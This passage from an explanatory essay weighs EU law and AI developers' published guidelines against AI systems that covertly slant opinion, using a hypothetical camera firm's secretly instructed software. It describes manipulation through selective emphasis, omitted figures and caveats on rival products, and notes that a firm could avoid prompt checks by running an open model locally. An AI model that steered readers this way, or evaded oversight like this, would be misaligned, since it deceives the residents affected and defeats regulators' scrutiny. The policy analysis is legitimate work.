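The camera firm's software clearly meets the first condition. A secret instruction to describe traffic charges warmly might meet the second, because the firm chose the technique on purpose, although it is hardly subliminal when residents can see every word. A prosecutor would have a stronger case under the third condition if the software left out the £1,400 than if it only used the word "relief", because residents need that figure to decide.

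The last two conditions are much harder to meet. If the wording changes the mind of one reader in a hundred, nobody can identify that reader. A lawful charge that raises money for buses is also not obviously a significant harm, even to the drivers who pay it. The ban fits a chatbot that manipulates a lonely person into handing over her savings better than one that slightly shifts a city's opinion. Camargo likewise does not think that undisclosed steering automatically breaks Article 5.

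In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aim and respects people's autonomy. They also account for systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The ban could therefore cover some unintended slants, but only if they also cause significant harm.

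The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines have been possible since August of that year. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A penalty that large could deter the firm, but only if a regulator could prove the aim or the effect. An audit might establish that the software is biased, but the regulator would probably need internal documents or a witness to prove why.

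### Why AI editing may still be legal

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law does not stop AI from changing the opinions in people's posts. They examine several parts of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but they don't discuss Article 5 of the AI Act. Their conclusion probably still holds, because Article 5 requires significant harm. They also describe the AI Act as not yet in force, which in late 2026 is true of only some of its provisions.

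Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the models, but it is unclear whether they have to test for biased editing. Developers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks, such as the large-scale spread of disinformation. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slightly shifting the opinion in a user's own post would count as a systemic risk.

The Act treats systems intended to influence elections, referendums or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings extra duties. LinkedIn's button for improving posts had no such purpose. The camera firm's software might have one if residents were about to vote on the charge. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what its supplier states in instructions and sales material, and a firm with a hidden aim will not state it there.

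Another rule requires labels on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council officer who reads the software's draft and signs it could meet both conditions. The notice would then need no label, even though the officer may know nothing about the firm's instruction.

The Digital Services Act seems more promising because it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. But researchers have yet to show that biased editing changes votes, and Tsirtsis and colleagues think judges might not accept it as a systemic risk without such evidence. The Act gives approved researchers a right to data from these platforms, which could help them test whether it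 does. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing this access.

The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* quotes Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, calling AI-mediated communication a form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with". The researchers have a good case on unintended slants. But a firm secretly paid to promote a product already falls under advertising law, which in many countries requires people to disclose commercial interests behind a recommendation. Those rules depend on someone being able to identify the advertisement. A chatbot can favour a sponsor by attaching caveats to every rival, which leaves no separate advertisement to label.

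### Rules that developers write themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behavior that describe concealed influence more precisely than the law does. OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering, and says that a model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution forbids its Claude models from creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

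The two documents would apply differently to the camera firm. OpenAI's rule against steering concerns the model's own agenda, so only other rules, such as those on honesty, could restrict an operator's agenda. Anthropic's document addresses operators directly, allowing them to restrict or adjust what Claude does but not to turn it against its users' basic interests. A system prompt that tells Claude to deceive council officers would break that rule, but one that asks for a warm tone about traffic charges might not, because businesses often have legitimate reasons to choose a tone.

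Both documents also mainly protect the person using the model. The officer is the user, while the residents who read her notice are not part of the conversation. If she openly asks for a persuasive notice, either company's model may write one, as a human copywriter would.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic trains Claude on statements such as "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", but acknowledges that its instructions aren't foolproof. In simulated conversations about influence operations, which use fake identities and invented content to manipulate opinion, Anthropic found that two models released in early 2026 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports that it was slightly more even-handed on politics than its predecessor but did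 worse in long conversations about influence operations. A request for a friendly notice about a traffic charge would look far more innocent than the requests in those tests.

When a firm uses a model through a developer's servers, the developer could check the firm's system prompt for secret instructions, which an outside auditor would have to infer from thousands of drafts. Customers may object to having their prompts inspected, and the camera firm could avoid the check by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers.
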